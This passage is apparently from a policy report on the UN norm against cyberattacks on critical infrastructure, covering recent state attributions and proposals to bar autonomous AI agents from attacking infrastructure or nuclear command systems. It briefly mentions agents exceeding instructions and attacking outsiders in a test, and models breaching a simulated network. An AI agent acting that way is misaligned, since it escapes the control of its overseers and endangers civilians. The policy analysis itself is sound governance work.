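The technical evidence pointed to Russia but not to a single agency. CERT Polska traced the servers and routers to the group Static Tundra, while the security company ESET blamed the GRU's Sandworm group with medium confidence. On 13 July 2026, the EU and the United Kingdom named Centre 16 of the FSB, Russia's security service. The norm is addressed to states, so it doesn't matter which Russian agency was responsible.

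The accusing governments chose different grounds:

- In the EU's *Cyber / Russia* statement, the member states called on Russia to adhere to the UN framework "and its norms" and to respect international law.
- Poland, the victim, described the sanctions as a reaction to acts that violated both international law and established norms, in the Polish government's *Statement on Russian malicious activities in cyberspace* (2026).
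- France added that Russia had itself endorsed the UN framework (French Foreign Ministry's *Statement of attribution to Russia of malicious cyber activities targeting France* (2026)).
- The British announcement, the UK government's *UK and EU strike Russian cyber networks with new sanctions*, called the attack reckless and irresponsible but cited no norm and no law.

Britain's silence about the law is consistent with Wright's view of sovereignty, since an attack that came with no demand and cut off nobody's supply is hard to describe as coercion or force. But a press release is weak evidence of a legal position. The announcement is also imprecise, because it warned that 500,000 people could have lost electricity, whereas CERT Polska's figure of nearly half a million refers to heat customers.

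None of these governments named 13(f). The EU came closest a week later at the UN's Global Mechanism, where it described the use of proxies as contrary to norms advising states "not to target the critical infrastructure of others", then cited the measures it had just taken against Russia (EU, 2026). Its paraphrase omitted the norm's legal clause, as the White House had done over Albania, and also omitted the requirement of damage.

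Peskov replied on 14 July that Russia did not accept the charges and that its accusers never supplied evidence. Российская газета's *Песков* (2026), a report in the Russian government's newspaper, adds that President Putin had said in June that no such accusation had been proved. In November, Peskov dismissed new claims about attacks on refrigeration systems in Europe as absurd (Коммерсантъ's *Песков счел абсурдными заявления о причастности России к кибератакам в Европе* (2026)).

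### Venezuela and Iran, 2026

The United States, which first promoted the norm, has since come closer than any other government to admitting an attack on a city's power supply. On 3 January 2026, American forces raided Caracas and captured President Nicolás Maduro in Operation Absolute Resolve. Trump told reporters that the city's lights had been largely turned off thanks to "a certain expertise that we have", but did not say what the expertise was. The New York Times later reported, citing American officials, that a cyberattack had cut the power for a few minutes in most of the city and for up to 36 hours in some districts near the base where Maduro was seized. American aircraft also bombed sites around Caracas that night, so it is hard to say how much of the longer outage the cyberattack caused.

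At the UN Security Council, the American ambassador defended the raid as a law enforcement operation, while other governments condemned it as a violation of Venezuela's sovereignty and the UN Charter. They argued about the raid as a whole and hardly mentioned the blackout or norm 13(f), although the raid's legality can affect whether the norm applies. If the raid was an unlawful use of force, a deliberate blackout that formed part of it was contrary to American obligations, and 13(f) covers it even on the narrow reading. If the raid was lawful, the United States can argue that the norm never applied.

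Less is public about Operation Epic Fury, the American campaign against Iran that began on 28 February 2026. General Dan Caine, the most senior American officer, said that cyber and space forces had moved first to disrupt Iran's ability to see, communicate and respond. That is a military purpose, but it does not show which networks they attacked or whether civilians used them. Just Security's *When AI Runs the Operations* cites both campaigns as evidence that cyber operations increasingly support conventional attacks. Neither campaign is good evidence that the United States rejects the norm, because no American official has explained how the norm applies to them. But Trump boasted about the blackout, which suggests that he saw little political risk in it.

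### How much a denial proves

How accused states reply matters to lawyers. In the Nicaragua case of 1986, the International Court of Justice reasoned that a state confirms a rule when it appears to break it but defends itself by claiming an exception. By that standard, a government that admitted attacking a power grid and argued that the grid was a lawful military target would support the norm more clearly than one that denied the attack.

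Russia and Iran have denied the attacks, and China has done so in public. None of them has claimed a right to shut down another country's power or public services in peacetime. This supports the norm only slightly, because governments have other reasons to deny such attacks. A denial can help them avoid sanctions or retaliation and protect methods they want to use again. Governments also routinely deny espionage, even though most international lawyers do not consider it unlawful in itself. A denial therefore shows that admitting an attack would harm the government, but not that the harm would come from norm 13(f).

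When governments accuse others, they tend to describe the norm broadly and leave out its legal clause. The British paper of 2019, which dealt with the United Kingdom's own capabilities, emphasised that clause. A drafter should expect governments to want a ban that restricts their adversaries more than themselves, and should ask each government to apply the text to one of its own operations.

### What incident counts show

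The available figures suggest that state-linked hackers target infrastructure often, and probably more often than they did in 2015. Microsoft, which sees attacks on its customers worldwide, reported that infrastructure's share of the state attacks it detected rose from 20 to 40 percent in the year to June 2022. It attributed much of the rise to Russia's war against Ukraine and its spying on Ukraine's allies. *Securing Cyberspace for Peace* (Mraz, 2026), a study for the UN's disarmament research institute, gives a share of nearly 40 percent for 2025. The Scottish magazine Holyrood reported that UK officials believe hostile states were behind about 75 percent of the incidents involving the country's critical national infrastructure in the year to May 2026.

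These shares depend heavily on which sectors count as critical. Mraz includes education, government and information technology, along with energy, water and health care. In a Microsoft breakdown of targets for 2023 and 2024 that he reproduces, the sectors on his list add up to about 71 percent, far more than 40 percent, so the two figures cannot rest on the same definition. He also gives a figure of 420 million attacks on infrastructure in a year, or about 13 every second, most of which must be automated attempts.

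Most counts also mix espionage with sabotage, although 13(f) concerns only damage and impairment. A hacker who copies an electricity company's emails and one who opens its circuit breakers may each be counted as one energy-sector incident. Mraz reports that some state-backed groups have moved towards pre-positioning (gaining access to a system so they can disrupt it later), which is even harder to classify.

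Even a perfect count of attacks would not isolate the norm's effect. The General Assembly endorsed the norms for all its members at once, so there is no group of states without them to compare. Since 2015, operators have also connected more equipment to the internet, investigators have become better at finding intruders, and Russia has launched a full-scale war. Any of these could raise the number of recorded attacks even if some states were holding back because of the norm. Disclosure is also slow, as it was for the second Polish heating plant. When a government decides against an attack, there is usually no record to count.

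Better evidence that the norm influences states would be internal records showing that a government's lawyers or commanders had rejected an operation because of 13(f), but such records are secret. The review of operations that the UN experts recommended in 2021 would at least create them.

### The 2019 call for public pledges

On 29 October 2019, ICT4Peace asked governments to pledge publicly to respect the norm, so that they would commit themselves before an attack instead of arguing after one. It argued that only a "demonstrable commitment" by states could turn a fragile restraint into settled practice.

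There is little sign that governments answered the call directly. Instead, they reaffirmed all eleven norms together in the UN reports of 2021 and 2025 and kept the legal clause. This is easy for a government to do because it does not have to say anything about its own cyber forces.

In July 2026, the EU (2026) told other members of the Global Mechanism that the norms "make it clear" that states should not use tools such as ransomware to disrupt critical infrastructure. It had also submitted an overview of how it carries out each norm. As an example, it cited norm 13(b), on weighing all the relevant information after an incident, and listed the agencies that gather and share such information. This is useful detail about defence and response, but the statement about ransomware describes what states in general should do and is not a promise by the 27 members about their own operations.

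Governments have made such promises about anti-satellite weapons. In April 2022, the United States pledged not to conduct destructive tests of ground-launched anti-satellite missiles, and more than thirty countries later made the same commitment. That pledge was narrow, and outsiders can detect a violation from the debris. A pledge not to launch cyberattacks on power grids could be just as specific, but violations would be much harder to detect.

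### Whether the norm has failed

There is a strong case that the norm has failed. Russia, China and the United States all had experts in the group that wrote it. Since then, Western governments have blamed Russia for blackouts in Ukraine and sabotage in Poland, American agencies have found Chinese hackers inside water and energy networks, and an American president has taken credit for a blackout in Caracas. Some of these acts may fall outside the wording of 13(f), but a norm that excludes them all would offer little protection. No public evidence shows that the norm has stopped any particular attack.

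The opposing view is that a norm can matter even if it doesn't prevent breaches, because it changes what governments have to justify and how others respond. Some evidence supports this. No Western government publicly blamed Russia for the first Ukrainian blackout until years later. After the attack on Poland, the EU and the United Kingdom named the responsible unit and imposed sanctions within seven months, and Poland and France both based their complaints partly on the UN norms. France could also point out that Russia had endorsed the rules it was accused of breaking, which it could not have done without the 2015 agreement.

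Yet the faster response to the Polish attack has other explanations. Poland belongs to the EU and NATO, Europe's relations with Russia had collapsed, and the EU had created a legal basis for cyber sanctions in 2019. Governments have also not cited the norm steadily more precisely over time, as they would have if it were becoming the standard way to judge such attacks. The American statement on Albania in 2022 followed the text of 13(f) more closely than anything the EU, Poland, France or the United Kingdom published about the Polish attack four years later.

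On this record, the norm has given governments language to condemn attacks on infrastructure but has done little visible to prevent them. This is partly because the norm is vague. An accuser can refer to "norms" without saying which one, and the accused can deny the facts without saying what it thinks the rule allows. A ban on autonomous attacks would need to make both harder, for instance by requiring the accuser to identify the protected target and the accused government to state whether its forces have orders not to attack such targets.

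## Proposals to apply the norm to autonomous AI operations

Researchers and campaigners have proposed several rules for AI agents that attack infrastructure. Most proposals name similar targets, and they differ mainly in what they would have governments do. Under some, states would confirm that norm 13(f) covers AI agents just as it covers any other tool. Others would add a rule that a person must decide on any attack against certain targets, including attacks that international law permits.

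### Confirming that the norm covers AI agents

The proposal closest to 13(f) comes from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank. In Just Security, Jam Kraprayoon and Shaun Ee recommended that states affirm that existing norms against attacking critical infrastructure and civilian targets "apply equally to autonomous cyber agents", and that states commit internationally not to deploy such agents against nuclear command systems. They also recommended that the United States require executive-level authorisation and a documented risk assessment for high-risk offensive operations, much as it already does for covert action.

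The affirmation would change little for infrastructure, because norm 13(f) already applies whatever tool a state uses. Its legal clause would also remain, so a government that considers an attack on a power station lawful when human hackers carry it out could say the same when an AI agent does. Kraprayoon and Ee refer to norms "prohibiting attacks on critical infrastructure", which is the broad reading of 13(f) that the drafting history supports less well.

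The proposed nuclear pledge is much stricter. It has no clause about other legal obligations and no exception for an attack that a person has ordered. But it is meant for very capable agents, which Just Security defines as systems able to run an operation that now takes tens of experienced hackers several months and at least a million dollars. A pledge that used this definition would not cover a less capable agent that got into a nuclear command network by mistake.

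### Requiring a person to decide

In April 2026, Kraprayoon and another IAPS researcher, Brianna Rosen, went further in the Foreign Affairs article *Cyberwar's New Frontier*. They argued that human limits had restrained even the most aggressive states. A long intrusion took months of expert work, and attackers had to keep weighing the value of staying in a network against the risk of discovery. Agents that work continuously weaken this restraint, and Rosen and Kraprayoon expect operators to give agents more independence as the agents become more reliable. According to IAPS's notice about the article, *In Foreign Affairs*, they believe existing legal and policy frameworks were not designed for this kind of threat.

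Lara Translate's *Cyberwar's New Frontier* summarises a proposal for the United States and China to agree that neither will attack critical infrastructure autonomously. The two governments would also adopt rules for reporting serious incidents and common tools for managing crises. Under this ban, an American or Chinese officer could still order an attack on a power grid, as long as people kept control of it. The ban would therefore require human control over such attacks but leave open whether states may attack infrastructure at all.

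*Advancing human control of military AI*, published by Brookings in September 2026, presents an American proposal and a Chinese one. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University wrote it, and both have taken part in an unofficial dialogue on AI and national security that Brookings and Tsinghua University have convened since 2019. Baptista and Chen (2026) reported the terms for Reuters in *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*. Sisson proposes that only humans have the authority to initiate AI-enabled cyberattacks on the other country's nuclear command systems or strategically important infrastructure. She is concerned that an autonomous system could malfunction, exceed its instructions or fall under someone else's control, and that the country under attack might struggle to tell whether its rival had ordered the attack.

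Jiang proposes explicit red lines against an AI system deciding by itself to use nuclear weapons and against autonomous attacks on nuclear command systems. He would also protect critical infrastructure, including energy, finance and health care. He wants the two countries to agree on what "meaningful human control" means, because otherwise both could use the phrase while allowing very different degrees of autonomy.

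Sisson's *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, an earlier paper from the same dialogue, includes a response in which Colin Kahl, formerly the Pentagon's head of policy, suggested a broader pledge. The United States and China would promise not to use AI to interfere with each other's nuclear command systems. Kahl meant this to supplement the November 2024 understanding between Presidents Biden and Xi that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, which covers only what a state does with its own nuclear forces.

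Suppose an American officer orders an agent to disable a Chinese nuclear communications relay, and the agent carries out the attack without help. Sisson's rule allows this because a person initiated the attack. Jiang's rule forbids it if choosing its own steps means the agent is attacking "autonomously", but allows it if the officer's order counts as enough control. Kahl's pledge forbids it however closely the officer supervises, and so does the pledge Kraprayoon and Ee recommend, if the agent is capable enough to meet their definition.

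### Rules about release and about harm

The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, a campaign run by the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, gives as an example a ban on the "uncontrolled release of cyberoffensive agents capable of disrupting critical infrastructure". This would mainly regulate the release of agents, not attacks on infrastructure. A company would violate the ban by letting anyone download such an agent, even if nobody ever used it against a power station, but an army could attack a power station with an agent it kept under control without violating it.

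The campaign then lists what this prohibition should cover at a minimum. One item comes closer to a target-based red line because it refers to autonomous attacks, from the first reconnaissance to the final effect, on "hardened critical infrastructure targets". However, the word "hardened" would exclude poorly defended sites, such as the wind and solar farms in Poland that attackers got into with default passwords. It works better as a measure of an agent's skill, since only a capable agent can break into a well-defended system. The other items are defined by method rather than target. They cover mass phishing by novices, and finding and exploiting software flaws faster than defenders can fix them.

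The organisers do not endorse any specific red line and leave the definitions to talks between scientists and diplomats, so it would be unfair to judge this wording as a finished clause. Their scheme covers some actors that 13(f) misses. They want all advanced AI providers to be held to the same thresholds, national regulators to license advanced systems, and an international body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency to check compliance.

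A group of Chinese and Western scientists, including Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao, defined their cyber red line by harm. After meeting in Beijing in March 2024, they stated that no AI system should be able to carry out cyberattacks on its own that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm. This covers a ruinous attack on a furniture chain, which a list of protected targets would omit, but it might not cover the sabotage of the second Polish heating plant, where staff kept the heat on. The words "able to" also make the red line a limit on capability. The OpenAI models that broke into the AI Security Institute's hardest simulated network without help have arguably crossed it already, at least with their safeguards off.

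The table compares the proposals. Its last column shows whether a state could still attack the protected target if a person made the decision.

| Proposal | Protected targets | Rule | Addressed to | Attack still possible if a person decides? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kraprayoon and Ee in Just Security, on infrastructure | Critical infrastructure, civilian targets | Existing norms apply to agents | All states | Yes, where existing norms allow it |
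| Kraprayoon and Ee in Just Security, on nuclear command | Nuclear command systems | No use of highly autonomous agents | All states | Not with such an agent |
| Rosen and Kraprayoon, as summarised by Lara Translate | Critical infrastructure | No autonomous attacks | United States, China | Yes |
| Sisson for Brookings | Nuclear command systems, strategically important infrastructure | Only a person may initiate an AI-enabled attack | United States, China | Yes |
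| Jiang for Brookings | Nuclear command systems; also energy, finance and health care | No autonomous attacks on nuclear command; protections for the rest | United States, China | Yes, with "meaningful human control" |
| Kahl in his response to Sisson | Nuclear command systems | No interference using AI | United States, China | Not with AI |
| *Global Call for AI Red Lines* | Critical infrastructure | No uncontrolled release of capable agents | States and AI providers | Yes, if the agent stays under control |
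| Beijing scientists' statement | None named | No AI able to cause serious losses by autonomous attack | Not specified | Yes |

### What each approach gains and costs

Confirming that the existing norm covers AI agents would require little negotiation, because all UN members have accepted 13(f) and a sentence about AI agents could be added to a commentary without reopening the text. New norms on AI have already failed to win consensus at the UN, so a more ambitious agreement will probably take years. A confirmation would also apply to every state, whereas most of the proposals to require a human decision involve only the United States and China.

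Confirming that the norm covers AI would have a limited effect, because it would not resolve the problems with the legal clause or the word "intentionally". If a military agent attacked a hospital without instructions, as some agents attacked outsiders in the AI Security Institute's test, its government could accept that 13(f) applies to AI and still say that it had intended no damage. A confirmation would deal with this only if it also treated the agent's choices as the state's own. A smaller risk is that if states agree that the norm "now" covers AI agents, someone may later argue that it did not cover them before, or that it doesn't cover the next technology until states meet again, so "already covers" would be safer wording.

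A rule requiring a human decision would add to existing law by barring a state from leaving an attack on a power station to an AI agent, even where the law of armed conflict permits the attack. It would also avoid the dispute over sovereignty, because it would apply whether or not the attack breaches another obligation. And it would cover an agent that enters a hospital's network when no person decided to attack the hospital. The state would have broken the rule by letting the agent get that far, whatever the state had intended.

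The rule's main weakness is that it permits the kind of attack states have actually carried out. As far as anyone knows, people decided to cut the power in Ukraine in 2015 and in Caracas in 2026, so a requirement for human approval would have stopped neither attack. NotPetya is a partial exception because people chose to release it, but probably nobody decided to attack a hospital group in Pennsylvania. The rule would have covered the damage to the hospital group if it required a human decision about each protected target, but not if it required only a decision to launch, as Sisson's wording suggests.

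It is also hard to say what counts as a decision, for example when an agent gives an officer a list of 400 systems to disable and the officer approves them all in a minute. Sun Chenghao, another participant in the Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue, warned in his response to Sisson that the human role in many systems amounts to formal approval, with little real opportunity to intervene. He wants states to be able to demonstrate that their control is genuine. In *Chinese Perspectives on Arms Control and Strategic Stability in Emerging Technologies*, Jiang called for more research on actual military uses of AI to settle what meaningful control looks like in practice. Until someone does that research, a government could satisfy the rule by adding a formal approval step that gives people little real control.

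Defence also makes the definition harder. Baptista and Chen report Jiang's warning that one country's defensive AI might respond automatically to suspicious activity, and that another country might take the response for an attack and retaliate. Drafters have to decide whether a person must approve an automated defence that reaches into a foreign power company's network. Requiring approval slows defenders against attackers who may need only minutes, but without that requirement attackers could easily label an autonomous attack "defence".

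The proposals also leave a difficulty unresolved. If both countries promise that only people will initiate attacks on nuclear command systems, each has more reason to treat any attack as deliberate. That could make an accident more dangerous unless the two governments have a way to explain it quickly, which is part of the case for Jiang's hotline.

Kraprayoon and Ee combine the two approaches. They recommend restating the norm for all states and, in the United States, also requiring high-level approval for risky operations. The approval requirement resembles the internal review that the UN experts recommended in 2021, but it specifies who must approve. A government can adopt such a rule without waiting for a rival to agree.

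### The argument against banning the agents themselves

None of these proposals would ban cyber agents altogether. Kraprayoon and Ee considered a blanket ban and judged it unlikely to succeed because the agents are too valuable to states. They add that attempts at cyber arms control have won little support and that states have not agreed on a binding treaty on lethal autonomous weapons.

Recent policy suggests that governments would resist a general ban on autonomous cyberattacks. In March 2026 the White House published a cyber strategy that promised to "rapidly adopt and promote agentic AI" for defence and disruption, as Just Security notes. *The Army Wants to Sic AI Agents on Its Enemies* (Biddle, 2026) describes documents that show the American military trying to deploy autonomous agents to hack its adversaries. The espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in 2025 suggests that China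 is experimenting with them too. A general ban would also stop governments from using agents to spy or to disrupt illicit weapons programmes, which many of them regard as legitimate.

Responding to Sisson, Kahl explains why such a ban would be hard to verify. Arms control works poorly when outsiders cannot tell a weapon from a civilian product, and offensive cyber software is likely to be in both military and civilian networks. Inspectors would need so much access that they might expose a country's secrets or weaknesses, which gives governments a reason to refuse.

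The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* is more optimistic about prohibition in general. It cites the treaties on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and landmines, some of which rival powers negotiated during the Cold War. The chemical weapons treaty is the best example, because its inspectors oversaw the destruction of more than 72,000 tonnes of declared stocks. But AI agents would be harder to inspect than chemicals, because they are software that their owners can copy in seconds. The biological weapons treaty may be a closer parallel. It has no inspectorate, and the Soviet Union ran a large secret programme in breach of it.

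The case against a general ban does not fully apply to a ban by target. A state that gives up autonomous attacks on hospitals can still use its agents for nearly everything else. It may lose nothing it wants by giving up attacks on nuclear command systems, since neither side benefits if a malfunctioning agent makes the other fear a first strike. A ban on attacking power grids is more doubtful. If the American agencies were right about Volt Typhoon, China spent years gaining the ability to disrupt American infrastructure, and it will not readily give up tools that make such operations cheaper.

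In September 2015, the United States and China were negotiating a promise not to be the first to launch cyberattacks on each other's critical infrastructure in peacetime, according to *US, China negotiating cyber warfare agreement* (Williams, 2015). Roll Call's *U.S., China Negotiating Cyber Arms Agreement* (2015) quoted an account in which American negotiators hoped that China would accept the UN principles in a bilateral deal. The agreement that the two presidents announced later that week did not include the promise. They agreed not to steal trade secrets for commercial gain, and welcomed the GGE's report. Unlike Rosen and Kraprayoon's ban, the promise would have covered human hackers as well as machines, but it would have applied only in peacetime.

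A deal between two governments also does nothing about criminals, as Lara Translate concedes in its summary. This is one reason some researchers put less faith in promises. Dubber and Lazar, in *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure*, argue that agents able to copy themselves and hide across many networks are harder to contain than physical weapons. They propose measures against the spread of such agents, defensive AI, and "analogue resilience", which in practice means keeping services able to run without networked computers. These measures would help a hospital no matter who attacked it, and they are compatible with a red line.

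### Where governments stand

The United States and China have agreed to talk about AI incidents, but neither has publicly endorsed a ban on autonomous attacks against particular targets. Before Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026, American officials proposed a dialogue in which the two countries would notify each other of AI-related national security incidents. *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (Lonergan, 2026) compares the official accounts of the visit. The American account announced a bilateral channel for incidents and a dialogue on "super intelligence", the administration's term for advanced AI. The Chinese account was more general but affirmed that AI must stay under human control.

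Lonergan does not regard the September agreement as arms control, because it has no means of enforcement or verification and would not restrain either country's AI development. She compares it with the voluntary confidence-building measures of the Cold War, which aimed to make rivals more transparent to each other and accidents less likely to escalate. Her comparison seems right, so someone drafting a target-based rule could raise it under the agreement but would find no text there to build on.

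According to the American account, the two sides were to hold their next exchange by November 2026. The Chinese wording on human control is close to the principle behind Sisson's and Jiang's proposals, and Lonergan notes that it echoes the 2024 understanding on nuclear weapons. But in the passages she quotes, neither account names a protected target or specifies how much human involvement is enough.

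Baptista and Chen reported in mid-September that neither government had publicly endorsed the Brookings-Tsinghua proposals. Both are wary of limits that might slow their own development of AI. Trump has warned that broad restraints could give China an advantage, and Beijing sees many American technology controls as attempts to preserve American dominance. China has placed AI in the foreign ministry department that handles nuclear weapons and missiles, so a proposal framed as arms control has an obvious recipient there. It has none in Washington, where the White House, the State Department, the Pentagon and other agencies share responsibility for AI.

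Official statements at the UN have been no more specific. China's disarmament ambassador, Shen Jian, told a June 2026 meeting in Geneva that military AI could increase the risk of miscalculation and that weapons should remain under human control. The EU's July statement to the Global Mechanism proposed no separate rule for AI agents. Fudan University reports that Jiang wants states to agree within the UN on red lines for military AI as soon as possible. The Global Call asked governments for an agreement by the end of 2026. Its own account of progress describes workshops and contacts with diplomats from more than twenty countries, but lists no red line on cyberattacks that governments have adopted.

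A less ambitious step may be possible sooner. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, suggested that Trump and Xi update the principles in a 2023 American-led framework on military AI, which 54 other countries support, and have their armed forces work out the details. It acknowledged China's poor record of complying with the 2015 cyber agreement, which is a reason to prefer commitments that each side can verify for itself. Neither side could verify compliance with a shared definition of human control in this way, but military officers are probably better placed than diplomats to write one.

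## Choosing which targets to protect

Most proposals for limiting AI agents would protect "critical infrastructure" without defining it. A ban has to define its target class, the category of systems it protects, so that someone can decide whether it covers a particular computer.

Governments judge whether infrastructure is critical by its purpose or by what would happen if it failed, according to Kastelic's *International Cooperation to Mitigate Cyber Operations against Critical Infrastructure*. American law uses the second test, and covers systems whose loss would have a "debilitating impact" on security, the economy or public health. That test suits a government deciding where to spend money on protection, but it is a poor fit for a ban because an attacker would have to predict the effects of a failure in another country to know whether the target was forbidden.

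### Four ways to define a class

The usual method is to protect whole sectors, which are branches of the economy such as energy or finance. A ban on attacking the energy sector would protect a power company's payroll office as well as its control room, and an attacker would only need to know the victim's line of business to comply. The ban's coverage would depend on how each sector is defined, which governments usually decide for domestic reasons. The European Union's Critical Entities Resilience Directive counts district heating as energy, so a ban using its definition would cover the Polish heating plants attacked in December 2025, while a ban on attacking "power grids" might not. A sector rule would not protect suppliers outside the listed sectors, such as the accounting-software firm whose update released NotPetya.

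A rule can instead protect a service, such as the delivery of drinking water, together with the systems that deliver it. In May 2021, criminals locked business computers at Colonial Pipeline, which carries nearly half the fuel used on the American East Coast. The company then shut down the pipeline for five days. The attackers had not touched the pipeline's controls, but a rule protecting the fuel supply could have covered the attack. A service rule leaves out the payroll office unless the service depends on it. It may also miss failed attacks, such as the one on the Polish wind farms, which kept generating electricity, so the rule has to cover attempts.

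Drafters choose which service to protect, but the operator largely determines the scope, because often nobody else, including the attacker, knows which servers the service depends on. According to European Sources Online's *Directive (EU) 2022/2557 on the resilience of critical entities*, the European Commission adopted a list of essential services for the directive's sectors in July 2023. The European Parliament describes this list as non-exhaustive. A non-exhaustive list works for regulators assessing risks, but under a ban, an attacker must be able to determine which services are covered.

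A list of named facilities leaves little doubt about what is protected, but it misses sites that are overlooked, secret or built since the last update. The state that owns the facilities normally draws up the list, and the United States has found this difficult even for its own purposes. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Critical Infrastructure* (2026), a federal database grew from 160 assets in 2003 to 77,069 in 2006 after officials asked the states and territories for nominations. It included petting zoos and water parks as well as nuclear power plants. San Francisco entered its light rail system as one asset, while New York entered its subway stations separately. By 2021 a later, classified list had 1,404 assets, and officials still told auditors that it was of little use. A state listing sites for foreign attackers to avoid would have an even stronger reason to pad the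 list.

The fourth method is to choose targets by type of system, for example the controllers that open valves and circuit breakers. It protects the equipment through which an intrusion can cause physical harm, whoever owns it. In November 2023, hackers linked to Iran took over the same make of controller at a water authority in Aliquippa, Pennsylvania, and at a brewery in the area. A rule about controllers would protect both, which is probably more than most drafters want. It would not have covered the attack on Colonial Pipeline, nor would it cover one that locks a hospital's patient records. Engineers would have to define which systems are protected and revise the definition as equipment changes.

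Drafters can combine these methods. *White House bans foreign-made equipment for power generation over cyber backdoor concerns* (Greig, 2026) reported attacks in July 2026 on water utilities in at least 12 American states. The following month, the federal cyber agency described malicious activity against more than 100 internet-exposed systems in the sector. A sector rule would cover all of those systems, while a rule about controllers would require someone to distinguish controllers from office computers. A clause protecting any system needed to treat or pump drinking water would fall between the two, covering an office computer only if the water supply depended on it.

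### National lists compared

The American list comes from a White House (2024) memorandum issued under President Biden. Its 16 sectors are chemicals, commercial facilities, communications, critical manufacturing, dams, the defence industry, emergency services, energy, finance, food and agriculture, government, health care, information technology, nuclear reactors and materials, transport, and water. The Trump administration wants the states to take over much of the work of protecting infrastructure, but Johnson (2026), in *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector*, still counted 16 sectors in August. Commercial facilities include shops, hotels and casinos, so a ban based on this list could protect a furniture shop as well as a hospital.

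The EU directive, in force since January 2023, covers 11 sectors: energy, transport, banking, financial market infrastructure, health, drinking water, waste water, digital infrastructure, public administration, space and food. The American list is longer, even though the EU splits finance and water into two sectors each, because it adds sectors such as chemicals, defence and emergency services. EU governments had until July 2026 to identify the individual operators the directive covers.

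China's Cybersecurity Law uses a narrower term, "critical information infrastructure", for networks and computer systems. The National People's Congress' *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China (Amended in 2025)* (2025) still requires the state to protect these systems from attack, intrusion, interference and damage. The amended law took effect on 1 January 2026, according to NPC Observer's *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China*. The definition, which the amendments did not change, covers public communications and information services, energy, transport, water conservancy, finance, public services and e-government. It also covers any other system whose destruction, failure or data leak could seriously endanger national security, the economy or the public interest. Regulations that took effect in 2021 added the defence industry. Sector regulators decide which operators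 qualify and notify them.

Russia's equivalent is Federal Law 187-FZ of 2017. It covers systems used in health care, science, transport, communications, energy, nuclear power, finance, property registration, defence, space, mining, metals and chemicals. Operators classify their own systems and report the result to a federal agency. Under amendments in force since September 2025, the government can also list the typical systems in each field, which brings Russian law closer to defining protected systems by type.

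The table compares the main sectors. "Not named" means that the law does not mention the sector separately, although a broader category may cover some of it.

| Sector | United States | EU | China | Russia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Transport | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Finance | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Communications | Yes | Yes, under digital infrastructure | Yes | Yes |
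| Health care | Yes | Yes | Not named | Yes |
| Drinking water | Yes | Yes | Partly, under water conservancy | Not named |
| Government | Yes | Yes, central government | Yes, as e-government | Not named |
| Food | Yes | Yes | Not named | Not named |
| Emergency services | Yes | Not named | Not named | Not named |
| Defence industry | Yes | Not named | Yes | Yes |
| Chemicals | Yes | Not named | Not named | Yes |
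| Space | Not named | Yes, ground stations | Not named | Yes |

A ban limited to energy, transport, finance and communications would protect stock exchanges but not hospitals, waterworks, food supplies or emergency services. In three of these four sectors, armed forces also share many networks with civilians, so states would find it especially hard to give up attacking those sectors.

The overlap between domestic laws is a poor starting point for a ban, because these laws cover what governments and operators should secure at home, not what a government would agree to leave alone abroad. Chinese regulators can treat a hospital as a public service even though China's legal definition of critical infrastructure doesn't mention health care. Russian law has no water sector, but that is not evidence that Russia would insist on a right to attack waterworks. A better starting point is the 2021 United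 Nations report, where experts from the United States, China, Russia and several EU countries all accepted health care and water as examples of critical infrastructure.

As members of the Shanghai Cooperation Organization, a security grouping, Russia and China also share a definition of critical infrastructure. It covers state facilities, systems and institutions if an impact on them may directly affect national security, including the security "of an individual, society and the state", as Kastelic quotes it. If negotiators adopted that wording, the class of protected targets would have almost no boundary.

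### Earlier lists and what became of them

President Biden tried to protect the whole American list of critical infrastructure. In the spring of 2021, ransomware gangs that American officials believed were operating from Russia disrupted Colonial Pipeline and the meat producer JBS. After meeting President Putin in Geneva on 16 June, Biden told reporters that he had given Putin a list of 16 kinds of critical infrastructure that should be off limits to attack "by cyber or any other means". The two governments agreed that their experts would discuss what was off limits, but Putin did not publicly accept the list.

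In July, the Russian-speaking gang REvil attacked Kaseya, an American software company, and through it up to 1,500 businesses. Russia arrested members of the gang in January 2022, saying it had acted at the United States' request. Russia invaded Ukraine the following month, and the talks ended without an agreed text. The arrests suggest that American pressure had some effect on criminals, but they don't show that Russia had accepted any of the 16 sectors as off limits to its own intelligence services. The list included the American defence industry, which any rival intelligence service was likely to target.

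India and Pakistan chose a much smaller class of targets. Under an agreement they signed on 31 December 1988, neither may undertake, encourage or take part in any action aimed at destroying or damaging the other's nuclear installations. The agreement covers power and research reactors, enrichment and reprocessing plants, and stores of significant amounts of radioactive material. The two governments have given each other the latitude and longitude of their installations every 1 January since 1992, including in 2026, less than eight months after a four-day armed conflict.

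There has been no confirmed attack by India or Pakistan on a nuclear site listed under their 1988 non-attack agreement. This is encouraging, but they might have held back without the agreement, because both have nuclear weapons and radioactive fallout could cross the border into the attacker's own territory. The agreement also has no inspectors, and each country reportedly left an enrichment plant off its first list. Still, this narrow promise and the yearly exchange of lists have survived several crises between two hostile states. The agreement's ban on "any action" is broad enough to include a cyberattack, though only one aimed at damage. It binds only India and Pakistan, so it doesn't cover intrusions by other countries, such as the 2019 case in which malware that researchers linked to North Korea reached the administrative network of India's Kudankulam nuclear plant.

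Article 56 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty on the law of armed conflict, protects dams, dykes and nuclear power stations. States must not attack them, even when they are military objectives, if the attack may release dangerous forces, such as the water behind a dam or radioactive material, and cause severe civilian losses. This is stricter than the ordinary rule, under which attackers weigh civilian harm against military gain.

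But Article 56 falls short of an absolute ban. A nuclear power station loses the protection if it supplies electricity in regular, significant and direct support of military operations and an attack is the only feasible way to stop that support. Similar exceptions apply to dams and dykes. The United Kingdom and France entered reservations when they joined, and the United States, India, Pakistan and Israel are not parties. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* contains a weaker rule that attackers must take "particular care" with these installations.

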